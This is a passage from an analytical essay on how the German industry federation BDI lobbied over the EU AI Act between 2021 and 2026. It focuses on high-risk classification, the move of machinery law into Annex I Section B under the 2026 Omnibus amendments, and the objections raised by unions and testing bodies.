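The Commission's change of course after the consultation is somewhat better evidence that the responses influenced it. The Commission had proposed to begin with a closed list of sectors, and the European Parliament also favoured a test that combined sectors and uses. The impact assessment instead relied on product law for safety components and on the risks of each particular use for other systems. The German government and DIGITALEUROPE had both criticised the weight given to sectors. The government feared that dangerous uses would escape regulation, while DIGITALEUROPE feared that harmless ones would be caught.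 Either of them may have persuaded the Commission, or its own staff may have reached the same conclusion when they tried to draw up the list.

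## What became of BDI's points under the AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The April 2021 proposal was the first legal text BDI could assess. BDI welcomed the risk-based approach but found the high-risk category too broad for industry. It called this breadth disproportionate and expected it to deter small companies and start-ups in particular from developing industrial AI. It wanted a balance between requirements for "undoubtedly risky" applications and conditions that favour innovation.

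BDI's examples only weakly support its complaint, because software that sorts e-mails or detects production errors would not normally have been high-risk under the proposal either. BDI would have had a stronger case against the proposal's definition of a safety component. It included any component whose failure would endanger people or property, and many faults in a factory can damage property. A safety component was high-risk only if its product also needed an outside assessment, but within that group the definition was broad. Five years later, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lawmakers accepted that the definition was unclear and risked making more systems high-risk than their dangers justified.

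### Exceptions within a horizontal law

By 2023 the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament had each adopted a position on the proposal and were negotiating the final text with the Commission. BDI did not argue against a horizontal law but asked for exceptions within it. In July, BDI and the employers' confederation BDA argued in *Kernforderungen zur EU-Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023) that the context and type of use should decide whether a system was high-risk, including when the AI was part of a product already covered by sectoral law. They also wanted exceptions for transport and medical devices.

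In September, BDI proposed a more precise rule in *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation*. AI in a regulated product would be high-risk only if it directly influenced the parts that made an outside assessment necessary. If a machine needed that assessment because of its press, software that controls the press's emergency stop would be high-risk, but software that predicts when the machine needs oil would not. BDI also warned that a strict duty of human oversight could effectively ban some highly automated processes, because they run too fast for a person to intervene or become more dangerous if someone does.

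These papers do not show that BDI had come to prefer a horizontal law. BDI explained in September that it had left out other changes it would have liked because only points already raised by one of the three institutions had a chance of success. None of the three had proposed dropping the horizontal law, so asking them to do so would have been futile.

### How the Act treated a machine

The EU published the AI Act in July 2024. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the timetable, explains that the law has two routes into the high-risk category. One is for products and their safety components, and the other is for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and decisions on public benefits.

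The product route depends on Annex I, a list of EU product laws in two sections. Section A originally contained twelve laws, including those on machinery, lifts, medical devices and radio equipment. Section B contained the laws on cars, aircraft, trains and some other vehicles and equipment.

Take the packaging robot again, and suppose that it has a camera trained to recognise people and stop the arm when somebody comes too close. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, its manufacturer would have gone through the following steps:

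1. Find the product law. The robot is a machine, and machinery law was in Section A.
2. Decide whether the camera is a safety component. It is, because its purpose is to prevent injuries.
3. Check whether machinery law requires an outside assessment. It does for some safety components based on machine learning, so suppose that this camera is one of them. The camera is then high-risk.
4. Meet the AI Act's requirements on training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and run a quality management system.
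5. Demonstrate all this in the conformity assessment that machinery law already required.

Only the last step resembles the sector-specific approach. Machinery law supplied the procedure, while the horizontal law supplied the requirements for the AI.

If a carmaker used a similar camera to brake for pedestrians, the car would come under Section B. The camera could still be high-risk, but almost none of the AI Act would apply to it directly, because the final Act kept the sectoral approach the Commission had proposed for cars. By contrast, recruitment software, which falls under Annex III, has no product law of its own, so the AI Act sets both the requirements and the procedure.

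### BDI's return to sectoral rules

About a year after the Act became law, BDI asked the EU to take industrial products out of it. Its position paper of 15 July 2025, *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, argued that industrial AI "must be viewed as an opportunity, not a risk" and that the Act should no longer cover products in Annex I. BDI said any rules that proved necessary could go into the sectoral laws.

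Later in the same paper, BDI made a milder proposal to merge the two sections of Annex I and treat every product as Section B treats cars. A merger would move the Act's AI requirements into machinery law, whereas exclusion would leave the robot's camera without them unless lawmakers later wrote some for machinery. BDI added the condition that sectoral rules must not go beyond the AI Act.

BDI's first reason was that technical standards for AI were late, and manufacturers could not tell whether they would conflict with the standards they already used. Its second was that the outside bodies that assess products were under strain. Its third was that Annex I products posed some of the lowest risks to fundamental rights in the Act but faced some of the heaviest duties. The first two are serious practical problems. The third is true of most machines, but it overlooks that the product route is mainly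 about safety, and a robot arm that cannot discriminate against anyone can still crush a hand.

BDI wanted the Section B approach for machines but objected to it for cars, because it thought vehicle approval rules already covered every relevant aspect of high-risk AI.

In the paper, BDI also wanted to exempt companies that supply AI to others in their own group, arguing that the Act's protections were mostly designed for public and consumer-facing services. But it accepted that these internal systems should be regulated where employees need protection, such as in recruitment and performance evaluation.

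In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to simplify the Act and delay parts of it. The proposal left machinery in Section A. BDI made three statements while the Parliament and the Council were considering it:

- On 23 February 2026, BDI (2026) repeated its call for a merger and asked for a delay of 24 months for all high-risk requirements. It also asked the EU not to impose consumer-style transparency duties on purely B2B uses, because contracts and documentation already inform professional operators.
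- On 10 March 2026, in its *Digital fitness check*, BDI made the same request about Annex I in almost the same words. It also opposed new labour legislation on AI, on the grounds that existing laws, "notably the AI Act", already protected workers sufficiently.
- In an undated press statement, issued before the negotiations ended in May 2026, BDI asked the EU to exclude applications already regulated under machinery law from the Act. This was the statement in which Holger Lösch compared the treatment of industrial AI with that of consumer applications.

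BDI's old argument about B2B dealings is most convincing in its request about transparency. An engineer who has chosen a vision system, negotiated its price and read its manual does not need a notice that it uses AI. Lösch's comparison describes the high-risk rules less accurately. The robot's camera was high-risk because it protects people from a dangerous machine, regardless of the buyer.

Industry's complaint about double regulation was partly right. ZVEI, the association of Germany's electrical and digital industry, argued in *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026) that a merger would spare industrial robots a costly double test. "Double test" is an exaggeration, because the Act already provided for a single conformity assessment, but much of the burden comes from the requirements themselves.

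### How the negotiations ended

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave its final approval by the end of the month, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July.

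BDI did not get the merger, but it got the part that mattered most to machine makers, which was moving machinery law from Section A to Section B. The other eleven laws stayed in Section A. Lawmakers explained that applying the AI Act and machinery law together "might lead to overlaps". That is hard to reconcile with another passage of the same regulation, according to which the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them".

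Under the change, the AI Act still determines whether the robot's camera is high-risk, but the duties will come from machinery law. The Commission must add them through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a commentary that reproduces the text, shows that the Commission has little freedom. The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and must offer a consistent level of protection. In principle, the manufacturer will not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explanation by Eurogip, a French organisation that works on occupational risks.

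The deal changed which law contains the duties for high-risk AI systems under machinery law, but not the test for whether those systems are high-risk. BDI's article on the deal, *AI Act Omnibus*, is therefore misleading when it says that they would no longer automatically be high-risk. Machine makers have won a sectoral law, but its AI requirements will largely come from the horizontal AI Act.

Makers of other Section A products got smaller concessions. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will reduce AI Act duties because a product law already offers equivalent protection. A product that needs an outside assessment only for a reason such as radio interference no longer meets the condition for high-risk status. Manufacturers who may assess their own products by following harmonised standards can still do so, provided standards or common specifications also cover the AI requirements.

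The lawmakers also narrowed the category of safety components, which BDI had complained about in 2021. AI used solely for performance optimisation, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component if it has no bearing on safety, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still is. A camera that checks bottles for scratches is now clearly outside the category, but one that checks brake discs for cracks is harder to classify, because its quality control affects safety.

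| AI system | Source of its AI duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that stops a robot arm | Machinery law, after the Commission amends it | By 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk safety component in a lift or medical device | AI Act, together with the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk safety component in a car or aircraft | The sector's own rules, as the EU updates them | No common date |
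| Recruitment software | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |

The new dates give companies 12 more months for Annex I products and 16 for Annex III uses, not the 24 that BDI wanted. But the dates are fixed, as BDI had asked, whereas the Commission had proposed a mechanism for deciding itself when the duties began. A manufacturer that sold the first unit of a high-risk product before the relevant date can also keep selling that product without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

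BDI made the least progress on B2B uses. The only change to the Act's transparency article concerned codes of practice, with no exemption for business customers. Recruitment software also remains high-risk.

Both BDI and its opponents thought industry had influenced the result. BDI wrote that several changes directly reflected input from industry, and the trade unionists Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani attributed the removal of machinery to sustained lobbying. BDI remained dissatisfied because companies in many other sectors still faced overlapping rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also thought the Act demanded too much of high-risk systems, and called the changes "more cosmetic than real".

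### The case against moving machinery

During the negotiations, opponents of the merger argued that sectoral laws were not ready for it. The open letter *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (11 March 2026) warned that moving high-risk products to Section B would fragment the rules and increase bureaucracy for companies. That month, TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) examined twelve EU laws and found AI-specific requirements only in machinery law, which dealt with just a few aspects. It concluded that taking these sectors out of the Act would in effect deregulate high-risk AI.

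TÜV AI.Lab belongs to German testing companies, which earn money from assessing products, but anyone can check its count against the laws. Its conclusion calls for more caution, because general safety duties apply to AI even where a law does not mention it. The finding is still a strong objection to excluding these products outright, as BDI had proposed in July 2025. It is a weaker objection to a transfer in which the Commission must write the missing requirements.

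Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue against the transfer itself in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation. Their example is a forklift truck whose AI system should brake before a collision. When the system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, the driver has to brake herself. Because there is no record, neither she nor a safety representative can establish afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

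They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork, so the move created a needless risk. Nobody yet knows exactly how the Commission will carry each requirement over, and the resulting rules could be weaker. In the meantime, manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, but a standard only explains how to meet a legal duty and cannot create one.

BDI has not replied to them directly, but its earlier papers contain an answer. It wanted to put AI requirements into machinery law, where manufacturers and assessors could apply them alongside the rules they already knew. In February 2026 it stressed that the aim was to align sectoral laws with the AI Act. It also argued that assessment bodies for machinery were already working at capacity, so extra duties without a clear place in the existing procedure would delay products without necessarily making them safer.

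BDI has the stronger argument on the transitional period. Ståhl and Romani describe the AI Act's duties as no longer applying to machinery, but the high-risk duties had not yet begun to apply to any product. If machinery had stayed in Section A, those duties would have started on 2 August 2028, which is also the deadline for the new machinery rules. The forklift driver loses a year of protection compared with the 2024 Act because of the general delay, and so does a patient whose medical device stayed in Section A.

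The unions' worry about what happens after that date is more serious. The duties start automatically for products under Section A, but for machinery they start only if the Commission has written them and neither the Parliament nor the Council has objected. If the Commission is late, the forklift's manufacturer will have no specific legal duty to meet the AI Act's standards for training data or logs, although general machinery law will still require the vehicle to be safe.

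Delay is quite possible, judging by the record on technical standards. The European standards bodies missed their first deadline for the AI Act, in April 2025, and a second in August. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. BDI estimated that companies would depend on up to 35 standards and would need at least a year to put even one into practice. On that estimate, machine makers would need the standards by August 2027. They also need to know by then what the Commission will require of them.
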